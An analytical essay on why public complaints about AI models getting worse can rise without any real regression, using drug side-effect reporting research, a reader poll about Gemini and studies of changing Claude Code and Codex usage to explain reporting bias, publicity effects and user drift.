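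Nobody seems to have measured p separately for different AI symptoms. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) sorted the problems that users of language models described in public and put 1.83% under performance degradation and 5.55% under software functionality failures, such as broken features and recurring errors. These figures can't show that degradation is rarer than functionality failures, because a user can recognise an error message at once but has to remember earlier answers to notice degradation.

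### Who reports

The FDA study *Sociodemographic Characteristics of Adverse Event Reporting* covers reports that patients and carers sent directly to the agency between 2011 and 2015. A quarter of US counties had fewer than 5.5 reports per 100,000 residents, and another quarter had more than 17.6. Reporting rates were lower in rural counties and in counties where more people had limited English, and higher in counties with higher incomes.

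After accounting for all these factors, the researchers found no association between the number of prescriptions per resident and reporting. Differences in people's willingness or ability to report may therefore have outweighed differences in exposure. But the study compared counties, not individuals, so it can't show which residents reported.

The mix of reporters can also change. In Germany, consumers sent 10% of all reports between 1978 and 2016 but about half between 2018 and 2021, and 87% of the later consumer reports were non-serious. A 2019 analysis found that the extra non-serious reports had not made signal detection in EudraVigilance less efficient. Dubrall and colleagues still consider the question open because consumer reports remained numerous after that analysis.

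Heavy users, programmers and people who write in English probably dominate public complaints about AI, but nobody seems to have measured this. For example, the person who started the thread *Codex is rapidly degrading* on OpenAI's developer forum claimed to have written over 300,000 lines of code with Codex in one month. The main complainant in another thread there, *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, was paying $200 a month. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a week has little reason to visit such a forum.

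Heavy users are over-represented in complaints partly because they encounter more failures. A person with 200 sessions a week should meet about 40 times as many failures as a person with five. But heavy users may also have longer sessions and larger projects, so their failure rate can differ from everyone else's. A regression that affects only long coding sessions would draw many complaints on a developer forum, while one that affects only Swahili might never appear there.

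The number of replies in a thread is also a poor measure of how many failures occurred. Replies in the Codex thread name at least three models and several ways of running the product, and many amount to "me too". One satisfied user wrote that a later model worked extremely well and asked the others which model and interface they were using and how it failed. Few satisfied users look for a thread about decline, so the lack of more such replies is weak evidence that few users were satisfied.

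Private feedback also comes from a selected group. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used conversations in which people had rated Claude's answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of positive ratings fell from 75.7% in October 2024 to 73.4% in November. According to the paper, people who rate answers may differ from other users, so the levels don't apply to Claude's traffic as a whole, but the trends are informative. That is true only if the mix of people who rate stays the same. If satisfied users had clicked thumbs-up about 11% less often in November, the share would have fallen by the same amount even if the answers hadn't changed.

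### The Weber effect

A product's age may also affect how many reports it receives. In 1984, J. C. P. Weber described how British reports of side effects from a group of anti-inflammatory painkillers rose for about two years after a drug's launch and then fell. Later writers treated this pattern, the "Weber effect", as a general rule. It can occur even when a drug's safety doesn't change. Suppose 10,000, 20,000 and then 25,000 people take a drug in its first three years, and one in 20 has a side effect each year. If doctors report 10% of cases in the first year, 8% in the second and 4% in the third, the regulator will receive 50, 80 and 50 reports.

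British doctors had a specific reason to lose interest in a new drug after two years. *The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) points out that official guidance at the time told prescribers to watch new drugs especially closely for their first two years. It also notes that Weber found a decline only in reports of mild reactions, while reports of serious ones stayed steady.

Hoffman and colleagues tested the rule on 62 drugs that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2010, using 334,984 reports. On average, reports rose for about nine months and then stayed roughly level. For 42 of the drugs, the record was long enough to check for a decline after the second year. Reports fell significantly for six and rose significantly for 14.

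The team concluded that the Weber effect was no longer a reason to distrust the FDA's data. Four of its five members worked for AdverseEvents, a company that uses those data, so they had some interest in that conclusion. More importantly, the team had no figures for how many people took each drug. If use was still growing while reports stayed level, reports per patient were falling.

McAdams, Governale and colleagues (2008) studied reports on four blood-pressure drugs in *Identifying patterns of adverse event reporting* and found no clear pattern over time in the raw counts. But when they divided the counts by the number of prescriptions, serious reports and reports sent directly to the FDA were highest in the first year and fell steadily afterwards for all four drugs. This doesn't match Weber's two-year peak, but it suggests that new drugs attract more reports for the same amount of use.

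The cause is uncertain even with the corrected figures. Doctors may have become less likely to report familiar side effects, which would lower p. The failure rate may also have fallen, because patients who react badly to a drug stop taking it. The same could happen with AI products if dissatisfied users leave.

More recent studies give mixed results. *Diverging Safety Signals* examined European reports on three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease, and found the two-year peak for only one of them. Researchers also use the term "Weber effect" loosely. *Computational pharmacovigilance of tranexamic acid* describes a "typical Weber effect" in reports about a drug that reduces bleeding, although those reports peaked in 2019, fifteen years after the data began.

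Complaints that an AI model has declined often start soon after its launch. Those about GPT-6 Astra began within about a week, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) observes that such complaints have followed almost every widely used model. This pattern resembles a Weber effect measured in days, but it doesn't show whether the complaints come from heavier use and closer attention or from real faults. Use and attention rise at launch, but new faults are also most likely then, as the problems with Astra's skills and engines showed. Users also disagree about the timing. One contributor to the Codex thread thought models are always at their worst in the beginning, while another in the GPT-5.5 thread thought they deteriorate when a successor is due.

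The nearest thing to a measurement is *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), which compares Reddit posts from before and after model releases. Some of its samples are very small. One has only 24 posts from before DeepSeek R1's release, so each post accounts for about four percentage points. The study also has no count of users, and its data don't show whether the rate of complaints changed or people chose to post about different things. A proper test would track complaints per session after many launches and compare them with quality measurements from the same days.

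### Missing exposure data

An AI company can use its request logs to correct for exposure. In the chatbot example, a week with twice the usual number of sessions produces 1,200 reports, but the rate is still 600 per million sessions. The company can also calculate the rate separately for each build, platform and country. But dividing by sessions does not correct for changes in p or B. After a false rumour, the company would still find 1,200 reports per million sessions, twice the normal rate, even though no fault had caused the increase.

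The denominator also has to cover the same people as the reports. The German study counted patients with prescriptions paid for by public health insurance, which generally stops covering contraceptives at 22. The reports included older women taking contraceptives, but the patient count missed some of these women, so their reporting rate came out too high. Dividing all complaints about a chatbot by its number of paying subscribers would cause the same error, since people on the free version complain too.

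Outsiders have to use a proxy instead, such as a public number that roughly tracks use. Drug researchers sometimes do this too. *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* had no patient numbers, so it used the amount of each drug's bulk powder that manufacturers had shipped.

Several proxies could serve for AI products, each with an obvious weakness:

- Companies sometimes announce how many weekly users they have, but too rarely to explain a wave that lasts ten days.
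- Downloads of a coding agent's command-line program can be counted daily, but automated systems download it repeatedly and many people install it without using it.
- Services that pass requests on to many companies' models may publish the traffic for each model. Their customers are mostly developers, and they miss everyone who uses the maker's own app.
- The total number of posts on a forum shows whether the forum itself has grown. It measures how much people talk about a product, which can rise without any extra use.

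A proxy that captures the same share of use every week, such as half, will show the right trend even if it doesn't give the true number of users. Even a rough proxy can sometimes rule out growth in use as the main explanation for a rise in complaints. If complaints double in a week while downloads, web traffic and developer traffic all rise by about 10%, extra use probably explains only a small part of the increase, unless new users encounter failures or complain far more often than existing ones.

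## How publicity and other people's complaints produce more complaints

A company can correct its complaint count for growth in use, but not for the effect of a newspaper story. In the formula R = (E × f × p) + B, publicity can raise p, the chance that a user reports a bad result, and B, the number of reports about sessions in which nothing was wrong. Publicity may also change what people experience. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have counted reports before and after warnings, television programmes and newspaper articles.

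### Three effects of publicity

Suppose a television programme links a common pill to headaches, and the regulator receives 500 reports of headaches in the next month. Some of these patients had been getting headaches from the pill for years without telling anyone. Their reports are late but correct, and the programme has raised p. Others get occasional headaches for unrelated reasons and now blame the pill, which raises B. Still others have new headaches that are real but caused by their expectations rather than by anything in the pill, which is called the nocebo effect.

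In a review, Faasse and Petrie distinguish nocebo symptoms, which people develop because they expect harm, from symptoms wrongly blamed on a treatment. "Stimulated reporting" covers all the extra reports that follow publicity, a warning or a request for reports, whichever effect produced them. "Reporting contagion" is narrower and covers only the reports people make because others have reported.

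The date a symptom began can sometimes rule out a nocebo effect, because a headache that started before the programme can't have been caused by it. A headache that started afterwards could have any of these explanations.

Wrongly blaming the product works a little differently with AI, because the failure a user complains about may be real. If a chatbot gets one answer in twenty wrong, anyone who has just read that it is getting worse will soon see an example. Publicity that leads the user to post that example raises p, because the failure is real even though the user is wrong to think failures have become more common. B rises when users blame the model for a vague request or a slow connection, or when an ordinary answer seems worse because they expected a bad one. The next section covers placebo experiments that test this last effect on AI users.

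### Whether safety alerts bring in more reports

If publicity reliably stimulated reports, they should increase after FDA safety alerts. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas et al., 2014) compared reports on 100 drugs in the two quarters before and the two quarters after an FDA alert. For 43 of the drugs, it made the same comparison around a "sham alert" dated five quarters before the real one.

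Reports rose by at least half after 7 of the 43 real alerts and 7 of the 43 sham ones. The median change was 1% for real alerts and 9% for sham alerts. The team also compared reports of the specific side effects named in the alerts in the year before and the year after each alert. The median change was a fall of about 5% for real alerts and a rise of 59% for sham ones, the opposite of what stimulated reporting would produce.

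But the sham alerts are a poor control for that last comparison. The year after a sham alert is the year just before the real one, and growing numbers of reports are one reason the FDA issues alerts. Part of the 59% may therefore be reports that led to the warning. The team also had no prescription figures. If doctors prescribed a drug less after an alert while the remaining patients reported more readily, the total could stay level. Quarterly counts could also hide a two-week burst of reports. AdverseEvents, which funded the same group's work on the Weber effect, also funded this study.

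Reports did rise sharply for some individual drugs. Reports of suicidal thoughts or behaviour with varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, rose by 1,022% over two quarters, according to the supplement to Hoffman and colleagues' paper. Other researchers have also found that reports increase for some drugs but not others. In *EXISTENCE OF NOTORIETY BIAS IN FDA ADVERSE EVENT REPORTING SYSTEM (FAERS) DATABASE*, reports rose after an alert or label change for 11 of 31 drugs and fell or stayed level for the other 20. In a check of 16 FDA warnings from 2010 to 2015, reports rose markedly after four. Some of the drugs with the biggest increases were also the subject of many legal claims, which can themselves lead to more reports.

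Growth in use can be mistaken for an effect of publicity. Reports of hair loss with the weight-loss drugs semaglutide and tirzepatide jumped around the time of an FDA notice in 2023, and *Alopecia Risk With GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists* discusses media attention as a possible cause. But the number of people taking these drugs was also rising quickly, so a count of reports can't show how much media attention contributed.

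### Notoriety bias

Publicity can also distort comparisons between products. Drug researchers often use the reporting odds ratio, a disproportionality score that is above 1 when a problem is over-represented among one drug's reports. The distortion of such scores by publicity is called notoriety bias, and *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* lists it among the explanations that analysts should rule out before blaming a drug.

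French researchers measured the bias by comparing scores in their national database before and after four safety alerts. One alert linked pergolide, a drug for Parkinson's disease, to damaged heart valves. The database held no such reports before the alert and 63 after it. Five of those cases had occurred before the alert, so it brought some unreported cases to light. The other 58 were probably reported because doctors had started to look for valve damage. The nocebo effect is an unlikely explanation, since expecting valve damage doesn't cause it.

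Another alert concerned strokes in people taking newer antipsychotic drugs. Reports rose from 1 to 16, and the score rose from 0.10 to 1.10. When the researchers left out cases involving blood-thinning drugs, the score rose from 0.14 to 2.0. An analyst would have seen strokes go from heavily under-represented to over-represented, though the drugs had not changed.

The effect can spread to similar products. After Bayer withdrew the cholesterol drug cerivastatin because of severe muscle breakdown, reports of the same problem with other statins increased from 25 to 63, and their score rose from 5.8 to 9.4. A widely reported fault in one company's model might likewise draw complaints about its competitors' models. After the remaining alert, about tuberculosis with infliximab, the score fell from 1,500 to 430, but there were only two reports before the alert and seven after, too few to mean much.

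Scores can also hold fairly steady while the number of reports rises sharply. In March 2007 the Dutch television programme *Radar* interviewed patients who blamed statins for pain, depression and other problems. About two million people watched, and a second broadcast told viewers where to report side effects. *Media attention and the influence on the reporting odds ratio* (van Hunsel, van Puijenbroek and colleagues, 2009) found that patients' reports about statins rose from 30 in the previous four months to 251 in the four months starting in March. Patients' reports about all other drugs rose only from 303 to 353, and health professionals' reports about statins showed no similar peak.

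The scores for pairs of drug and side effect before and after the broadcast had a correlation of 0.83, so the mix of complaints stayed broadly the same. However, muscle pain rose from 34% to 44% of patients' statin reports, and joint pain rose from 10% to 19%.

Publicity could still have inflated the scores despite this result, because a correlation stays high even if every score doubles. The samples were also small. Memory problems rose from 4 of 154 reports to 16 of 251, more than doubling their share, but with so few cases the team could not rule out chance.

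### Eltroxin in New Zealand

Two thyroid drugs are a closer parallel to a silent regression, because their makers changed the contents and kept the name. Eltroxin is a brand of levothyroxine, a hormone that people with an underactive thyroid take every day. In 2007 GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) moved production of New Zealand's tablets from Canada to Germany and changed their inactive ingredients, size and colour, but not their active ingredient. About 70,000 New Zealanders took levothyroxine, and Eltroxin was the only government-funded brand.

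In the more than 30 years before October 2007, the national reporting centre received 14 reports about thyroxine. By August 4, 2008, it had received 462 about the new tablets, according to bpac NZ, which publishes advice for doctors. Of these, 419 arrived after the media began covering the story in mid-June. The total eventually passed 1,400. Monthly reports peaked at 492 in September and fell to 21 in November, after the government had approved two alternative brands.

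Faasse, Gamble and colleagues, in *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, compared daily reports in the month before and the month after each of three television stories. The median number of daily reports rose from 0 to 13.5 after the first story and from 6 to 18.5 after the second. It rose from 12 to 15.5 after the third, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Reports of symptoms mentioned in the first two stories increased the most.

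Regional differences also suggest that publicity increased reporting. Auckland, where the local media paid the story little attention, had 31% of the population but sent 16% of the reports. Three regions with heavy newspaper coverage had 22% of the population and sent 41% of the reports, about 3.6 times as many per resident as Auckland. Many patients also believed a rumour that Pharmac, the state drug-buying agency, had changed the tablets to save money, although the new ones cost more.

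A later switch in New Zealand separates the effect of the change from the effect of the coverage more clearly. In 2017 Pharmac moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine, and press coverage followed in 2018. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* found a jump in reports after television coverage, with an effect 211% greater than that of print articles. The switch had happened months earlier, so it is unlikely to explain the jump. Despite its title, the study counted reports and did not measure symptoms, so it can't show whether patients felt worse after watching television or only became more willing to report.

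The Eltroxin figures don't settle this question either. About half of the symptoms that patients reported, such as weight gain and tiredness, can come from too little thyroid hormone. Others, such as itchy eyes and rashes, are harder to explain that way.

Dew, Gardner and colleagues (2018), in *Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety*, argue that drug monitoring worked better than usual in this episode. They say patients normally report few side effects, and media attention brought out reactions that would have stayed hidden. This is numerically possible. If the new tablets had caused side effects in only 5% of the 70,000 patients, that would be 3,500 people, and 1,400 reports would mean that 40% of them reported. Forty-three of the reports came before the coverage, three times as many as in the previous three decades. But GSK had already written to doctors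 about the change, so even these early reports weren't entirely free of suggestion.

The regulator, Medsafe, had approved the tablets based on a trial in 36 healthy volunteers, who took a single large dose of the new tablet and of an older one. Two medicines count as equivalent if the ratio of their average blood levels, including its margin of error, lies between 80% and 125%. Medsafe's *Eltroxin Formulation Change* (2013) reports that all the measures passed except the peak level after subtracting the body's own hormone, which had a range of 77% to 89%. Medsafe accepted this because the hormone stays in the body for days, so a brief peak matters little.

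Independent laboratory tests found the right ingredients in the right amounts. Medsafe still expected a small number of patients to notice a difference, because small changes in how the body absorbs levothyroxine can matter. The UK regulator later reviewed the case and concluded that Medsafe had acted appropriately.

The evidence hardest to reconcile with a purely psychological explanation comes from Israel, where the composition of Eltroxin changed in February 2011. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* reports that health professionals began to hear of adverse events, mostly signs of too much or too little thyroid hormone, before they knew that the tablets had changed. They therefore didn't connect the two, and couldn't have passed on suspicions about the change to patients. This evidence is only suggestive, because the account doesn't say how many patients were involved or what they knew.

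### Levothyrox in France

France had the same dispute on a larger scale. According to the drug bulletin Prescrire, the hormone content of Levothyrox, the main French brand of levothyroxine, varied over time and between batches, and in 2012 the country's regulator asked for a more stable formula. The new tablets went on sale in March 2017 with mannitol and citric acid in place of lactose.

French patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects in 2017, 42% of all those the country collected that year, and most concerned the new formulation of Levothyrox. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* gives these figures and cites an earlier study of the reports that found no pharmacological explanation for them. Staff at the regional centre in Nice reviewed 1,544 patient reports, of which 1,372 were about Levothyrox.

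Several findings support the nocebo account, or at least count against a toxic formula. The equivalence trial was much larger than New Zealand's and used stricter limits of 90% to 111%. According to *Levothyroxine*, a post on a forum for specialists in such trials, 204 volunteers completed the trial and absorbed, on average, 99.3% as much hormone from the new tablets as from the old. A copy of an article by the drug-information publisher VIDAL shows that blood tests were normal in 67% of the patients who reported side effects. The French regulator, ANSM, analysed the reports and found no new type of side effect and nothing that explained the reports.

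The strongest evidence is EPI-PHARE's *Consequences of switching to the new Levothyrox formula in France* (2019), which uses national health-insurance records covering more than two million patients. It reports no increase in deaths, hospital stays or sick leave of at least seven days, or in the use of painkillers, migraine drugs or other treatments for the kinds of symptoms people had complained of.

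These records don't depend on who chose to complain, which makes them far better evidence on serious harm than any number of spontaneous reports. They are less informative about mild harm, because people don't claim insurance for feeling tired or losing hair. Harm to a small group would also be hard to detect. If 1% of patients felt ill after the switch and half of them started taking painkillers, the share of all patients on painkillers would rise by at most half a percentage point, which normal yearly variation could hide. Doctors did order 31% more tests of thyroid-stimulating hormone, the usual check on the dose, after the switch, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien. Either patients' worry or doses that no longer suited them could explain the increase.

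Concordet, Gandia and colleagues (2019), in *Levothyrox® New and Old Formulations*, challenged the equivalence trial because an average can hide individual differences. If half of the volunteers absorbed 20% more from the new tablet and the other half 20% less, the averages would match, but every patient who switched would get the wrong dose. They reanalysed the trial volunteer by volunteer and, according to the summary by Nicolas (2019) in *Comment on*, found that more than 50% fell outside the equivalence range.

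This doesn't show that half of all patients react differently to the new formula, because each volunteer took each formula only once and people absorb different amounts of the same tablet on different days. Some volunteers would have fallen outside the range if they had taken the old tablet twice. A trial that gave everyone each formula at least twice could separate this day-to-day variation from a lasting difference between the tablets. Concordet's team also claimed less than many readers assumed. They say in *Authors' Reply to Coste et al* that they never set out to explain the reported symptoms, only to dispute that average equivalence proves patients can safely switch.

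ANSM concluded that the cohort study did not support the idea that the new formula was toxic, but reflected difficulties that some patients had when the formula changed. An analysis that ANSM published later found that reports of serious cases had fallen by 90% for Levothyrox and by 67% for other levothyroxine products. Fading publicity would explain both declines, but so would patients gradually finding the right dose of whichever brand they ended up taking.

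Most likely, in both episodes, a real change upset a minority of patients and publicity then multiplied the reports, adding many that had nothing to do with the tablets. An AI company that answers complaints with an unchanged benchmark score is also relying on an average, which could stay the same if a new build improved on short questions and declined on long coding sessions.

### The Gemini poll

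On October 14, 2026, the technology site Android Authority asked its readers, "Do you feel that Google Gemini has gotten worse in recent months?" The poll came at the end of *Wait, is Google Gemini really getting 'dumber'?* (Walker, 2026), which quoted Reddit users who thought Gemini had gotten worse. Walker published the results on November 3 in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (2026). Of more than 1,200 votes, over 60% were yes, just under 20% were no and 14.6% were unsure. The other 5.6% came from people who didn't use Gemini. Excluding them, just under 65% voted yes.

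The voters selected themselves, so the poll could be wrong by much more than the margin of error for a random sample of Gemini users, which would be about three percentage points. An annoyed user is more likely to open an article with that headline and to vote at the end of it. If only 30% of Gemini users thought it had become worse, but they were 3.5 times as likely to vote as everyone else, they would cast 60% of the votes. A larger poll with the same bias would have a smaller margin of error but the same wrong result.

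The setting may also have influenced the answers. Before readers reached the question, they had seen several complaints, and Walker had called Gemini "horrendous" as a replacement for Google's older voice assistant. Gemini is the name of both a family of models and an assistant on phones and in cars, so a reader who missed the old assistant could vote yes without having noticed any change in a model. The question also had no option for people who thought Gemini had improved.

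People still cast more than 700 votes in the poll to say that Gemini had declined, which is a reason to look further. An investigation could start with problems raised in the comments, such as image generation on the free tier or shorter answers from the Pro model. Some of these users had lost something real, but Google had recently announced the new limits on free and cheap plans, so that change was not silent.

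Repeating this poll every month with the same kind of readers would show whether 60% is unusual for Gemini. Asking about ChatGPT and Claude at the same time would show whether readers tend to think all AI is getting worse. Even then, news coverage could change the answers without any change in the product. The poll was itself a form of publicity, since Reddit complaints led to an article that invited more complaints, and the results made another headline.

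### A model of complaints that trigger complaints

Statisticians describe this kind of feedback with self-exciting models, also called Hawkes models after Alan Hawkes, who introduced them in 1971. Seismologists use them for earthquakes, where each shock makes further shocks more likely for a while. Applied to complaints, a simple version is:

λ(t) = μ + Σ α e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the expected rate of complaints at time t, for example in complaints per day, and μ is the background rate of complaints that no earlier complaint prompted. The sum runs over all earlier complaints, and tᵢ is the time of the i-th one. Each new complaint immediately raises the rate by α, and β sets how quickly that increase fades.

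Dividing α by β gives the branching ratio, n, the average number of further complaints that one complaint directly triggers. Suppose μ is 20 complaints a day, α is 0.3 a day and β is 0.5 a day. Each complaint then adds 0.3 to the daily rate at first and about 0.11 two days later, and n is 0.6. On average, a hundred original complaints trigger 60 more, which trigger 36, which trigger about 22, and so on. The total approaches 250, because each original complaint leads on average to 1/(1 − n) complaints, including itself.

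With 20 original complaints a day, the maker would therefore receive about 50 a day in the long run. If n rose to 0.8, perhaps because a forum began to show complaints more prominently, the maker would receive 100 a day, twice as many, even though the number of people with their own reason to complain had stayed the same. If n reached 1 or more, complaints would keep growing until some limit outside the model stopped them, such as the number of users with something left to report.

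The branching ratio measures how complaints arise, not whether they are true. The Dutch viewers who reported muscle pain after watching other patients on television may have been right about the cause. A triggered complaint about AI can also describe a real fault that the user would otherwise have put up with.

### Why a shared cause can look like contagion

Suppose a faulty build of a coding agent runs from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. Users normally send two complaints an hour, but during those six hours they send 20 an hour, without seeing one another's complaints. The build caused the increase, but an analyst who fits a Hawkes model with a constant background rate μ will probably conclude from the bunching that the complaints triggered one another. A newspaper article can produce the same pattern by reaching thousands of readers at once.

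The analyst could let the background rate μ vary over time, but if μ can follow every bump in the data, the analyst risks the opposite mistake of attributing real contagion to changes in the background rate. The jump in negative reports about Claude on August 29, 2025 fits either explanation if the analyst looks only at when the reports were made. Anthropic's routing records linked the jump to a change in the servers.

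More detailed times help distinguish a real fault from contagion. A fault that starts with a release should affect unconnected users in many places at once, whereas contagion should spread outward from particular posts after a delay. The time each user first had the problem is even more useful than the time they posted. If twenty people complain on Friday and their session logs show that the trouble began on Tuesday for all of them, they probably met the same fault. If it began on twenty different dates over the past year, they more likely complained on Friday because of something they read.

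To test whether complaints spread through people seeing each other's posts, an investigator might compare followers of someone who complained with non-followers who use the same version for similar work. But followers may complain more even without that influence, because people who follow each other often share tools and habits and so meet the same bugs. For example, programmers who all use one plug-in could all complain within an hour without influencing each other.

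The most valuable complaints come from people who have not seen the publicity. They include private feedback sent before the first public post and complaints from countries where the press did not cover the story. A company with enough of these complaints, and a record of when the publicity began, could compare four groups of users. The table gives invented figures for complaints per 10,000 sessions, based on three assumptions: 2% of sessions fail on a sound build, 10% fail on a faulty one, and users report 1% of failures when there is no publicity.

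| Group | If publicity triples the chance of reporting a failure | If publicity adds four complaints without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sound build, no publicity | 2 | 2 |
| Sound build, publicity | 6 | 6 |
| Faulty build, no publicity | 10 | 10 |
| Faulty build, publicity | 30 | 14 |

In both columns, the faulty build draws more complaints even among users who saw no publicity, which is good evidence of a real fault. The last row helps show what the publicity did. If it made people more willing to report failures, it multiplies the effect of the fault. If it led them to complain when nothing had failed, or made good answers seem bad, it adds roughly the same number of complaints to both builds. This comparison requires the groups to be alike in other ways. People who read about AI products probably also use them more, and for harder tasks, so they would encounter more failures even without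 the publicity.

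## When the users change and the model does not

An unchanged product can draw more complaints, even without bad publicity, because its users have changed. This user drift takes four main forms. Users may set harder tasks as they come to trust the model, or work in longer sessions with more elaborate setups. New users may have different skills, and users may come to expect more of the model.

Harder tasks, longer sessions and less skilled users raise the failure rate. Higher expectations mainly lead to more reports at the same failure rate, because people complain about flaws they used to overlook or accept.

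### Harder tasks

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The estimated value of the typical task rose by about 25%, and that of the average session by 27%.

Anthropic estimated what the work in each session would cost on a freelance marketplace and calibrated the estimates against a public set of real job postings. It puts little weight on the dollar amounts because sessions match postings only loosely. Changes over time are more reliable, because an error that stays the same from month to month cancels out in the comparison.

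A task's value is probably only loosely related to its difficulty for a model. A freelancer's price depends on how long the job takes a person and how rare the skill is, which may have little to do with how often a model fails at it. Converting hundreds of files to a new format might cost more than finding one subtle bug, yet be much easier for the model. Anthropic nevertheless uses price as a stand-in for complexity. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the average value roughly doubled from the least to the most expert users, and Anthropic suggests that experts get stuck on harder problems. That is reasonable, but it depends on the untested assumption that price measures complexity.

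The mix of work changed too. Fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while writing and data analysis together doubled to about 20%. But estimated value also rose within each main kind of work, by 43% for building software and 32% for fixing it, so the change in mix can't explain the whole increase.

These seven months include the wave of complaints about Claude Code in March and April 2026. If more valuable tasks had caused that wave, success rates should have fallen. In sessions that produced code, success rates rose over the seven months, presumably because the models also improved, but they could still have dropped for a few weeks.

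Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, measured difficulty more directly for OpenAI's Codex by having a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each user's requests. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% by May 2026. For requests estimated at more than eight hours, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

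Those figures also rise when people use Codex more. If one request in 100 is that long, someone who sends two a month has a 2% chance of sending at least one long request, and someone who sends 30 has a 26% chance.

Neither study shows that growing trust was the reason. Models improved during these months, so people may have set harder tasks because the tools could now do them. In a survey of developers, *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), heavier users trusted coding agents somewhat more and were more willing to take risks for a bigger reward. But people who trusted agents from the start may have used them more. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes people who grew more comfortable letting an agent plan and send emails once it had proved consistent. Their comfort grew most for routine first messages and hardly changed for emails that clarified something.

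### How a new mix of tasks looks like a decline

Suppose a model's success rates stay at 90% on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones, while hard tasks rise from 20% to 50% of the total.

| Per 100 tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 72 of 80 succeed | 45 of 50 succeed |
| Hard tasks | 10 of 20 succeed | 25 of 50 succeed |
| All tasks | 82 succeed | 70 succeed |

Overall success falls by 12 percentage points even though the model has not changed. Failures rise from 18 to 30 per 100 tasks, so if users report the same share of failures as before, failure reports increase by two-thirds.

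The fall disappears when an analyst compares easy and hard tasks separately, because easy tasks succeed 90% of the time in both periods and hard tasks 50%. To get a single figure, the analyst can apply each period's success rates to the same mix of tasks. Using the original mix gives 82% for both periods. Epidemiologists use this method, called standardisation, to compare death rates in countries with older and younger populations.

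A real fault still shows up after standardisation. If success on hard tasks also dropped from 50% to 40%, overall success after the change would be 65%, and the standardised figure would fall from 82% to 80%. Those two points are the model's share of the decline at the original mix. At the new mix, the same fault lowers success by five points, so users who have moved on to harder work are affected more.

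The comparison depends on sorting tasks fairly by difficulty. If "hard" covers everything from a two-hour job to a two-week one, tasks can get harder within the category, and the model will again seem to have declined when it hasn't. The difficulty label should also be based on the request alone. If someone judges difficulty from the whole session, easy tasks will look hard when a worsened model struggles with them, and the comparison will hide a real regression. A request's position in the conversation matters too. Johnston and colleagues found that the first request was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work.

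### Longer sessions and more elaborate setups

A longer session gives the model more chances to go wrong. In a typical Claude Code session, the user sends about four prompts, and each sets off about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. If each action had a 1% chance of a mistake that ruins the result, a session of 40 actions would succeed 67% of the time, and one of 80 actions 45%. Models often recover from mistakes, so the actual drop may be smaller.

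Some users' setups have also become more elaborate. In June 2026, 26.6% of Codex users had skills, the reusable instructions that caused trouble with GPT-6 Astra, and more than 10% ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Someone supervising several agents presumably has less time to catch each one's mistakes, so more mistakes would remain in the finished work.

A change in how people use a product can expose a real weakness in it, as it did with Codex's repeated summarising in 2025. A user who moved from short sessions to long ones would have been right to say that Codex worked less well for them, even if OpenAI had changed nothing. This isn't a silent regression, because the product hasn't declined, but the maker can still fix the weakness, and truthfully telling users that the model is unchanged would do little to help them.

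### A changing mix of users

The number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, and growth was faster among people who weren't software developers. In Claude Code, the fastest-growing occupations outside software were management, sales and law.

Newcomers from other professions may matter less than expected. Anthropic had an AI model judge whether each session achieved what the user wanted, and counted a success as verified if there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for everyone else.

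Knowledge of the task made a bigger difference. Users the model rated as novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic compared sessions matched by month, type of work, subject, estimated value and broad occupation. If novices succeed 15% of the time and others 30%, a rise in the novices' share of sessions from 10% to 30% would lower overall success from 28.5% to 25.5%.

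The expertise rating applies to the task, not the person, so an experienced customer can count as a novice again. For example, a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner at Rust. Success can therefore fall when existing users try unfamiliar work, even if no new users arrive. However, the same model rated both expertise and success from the sessions, so some of the gap in success between novices and experts may come from how it judges sessions that go well.

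### Rising expectations

First impressions of a new tool may be too favourable. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) asked students how their trust in a coding assistant had changed. After a lecture in which they first used it, nearly half trusted it more and 16.9% trusted it less. After longer use, increases in trust were less common and decreases more common. Someone who saw only the later responses might have concluded that the assistant was getting worse.

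The strongest evidence of rising standards comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analyses 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average of 17.1%. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

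In 2024, when voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start, so they had not become worse at telling the models apart. A change in who was voting doesn't explain the result either, because individual voters became harsher over time. Newcomers were also harsher on their first recorded vote than earlier newcomers had been.

Harder questions are another possible explanation. After the researchers adjusted for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, the rise was still 1.63 points a month. For easy, single-question prompts in English, it was 1.30. They didn't have the text of the prompts, so they may have missed some of the change in difficulty. They also couldn't tell whether people wanted better answers or had learned to spot more flaws.

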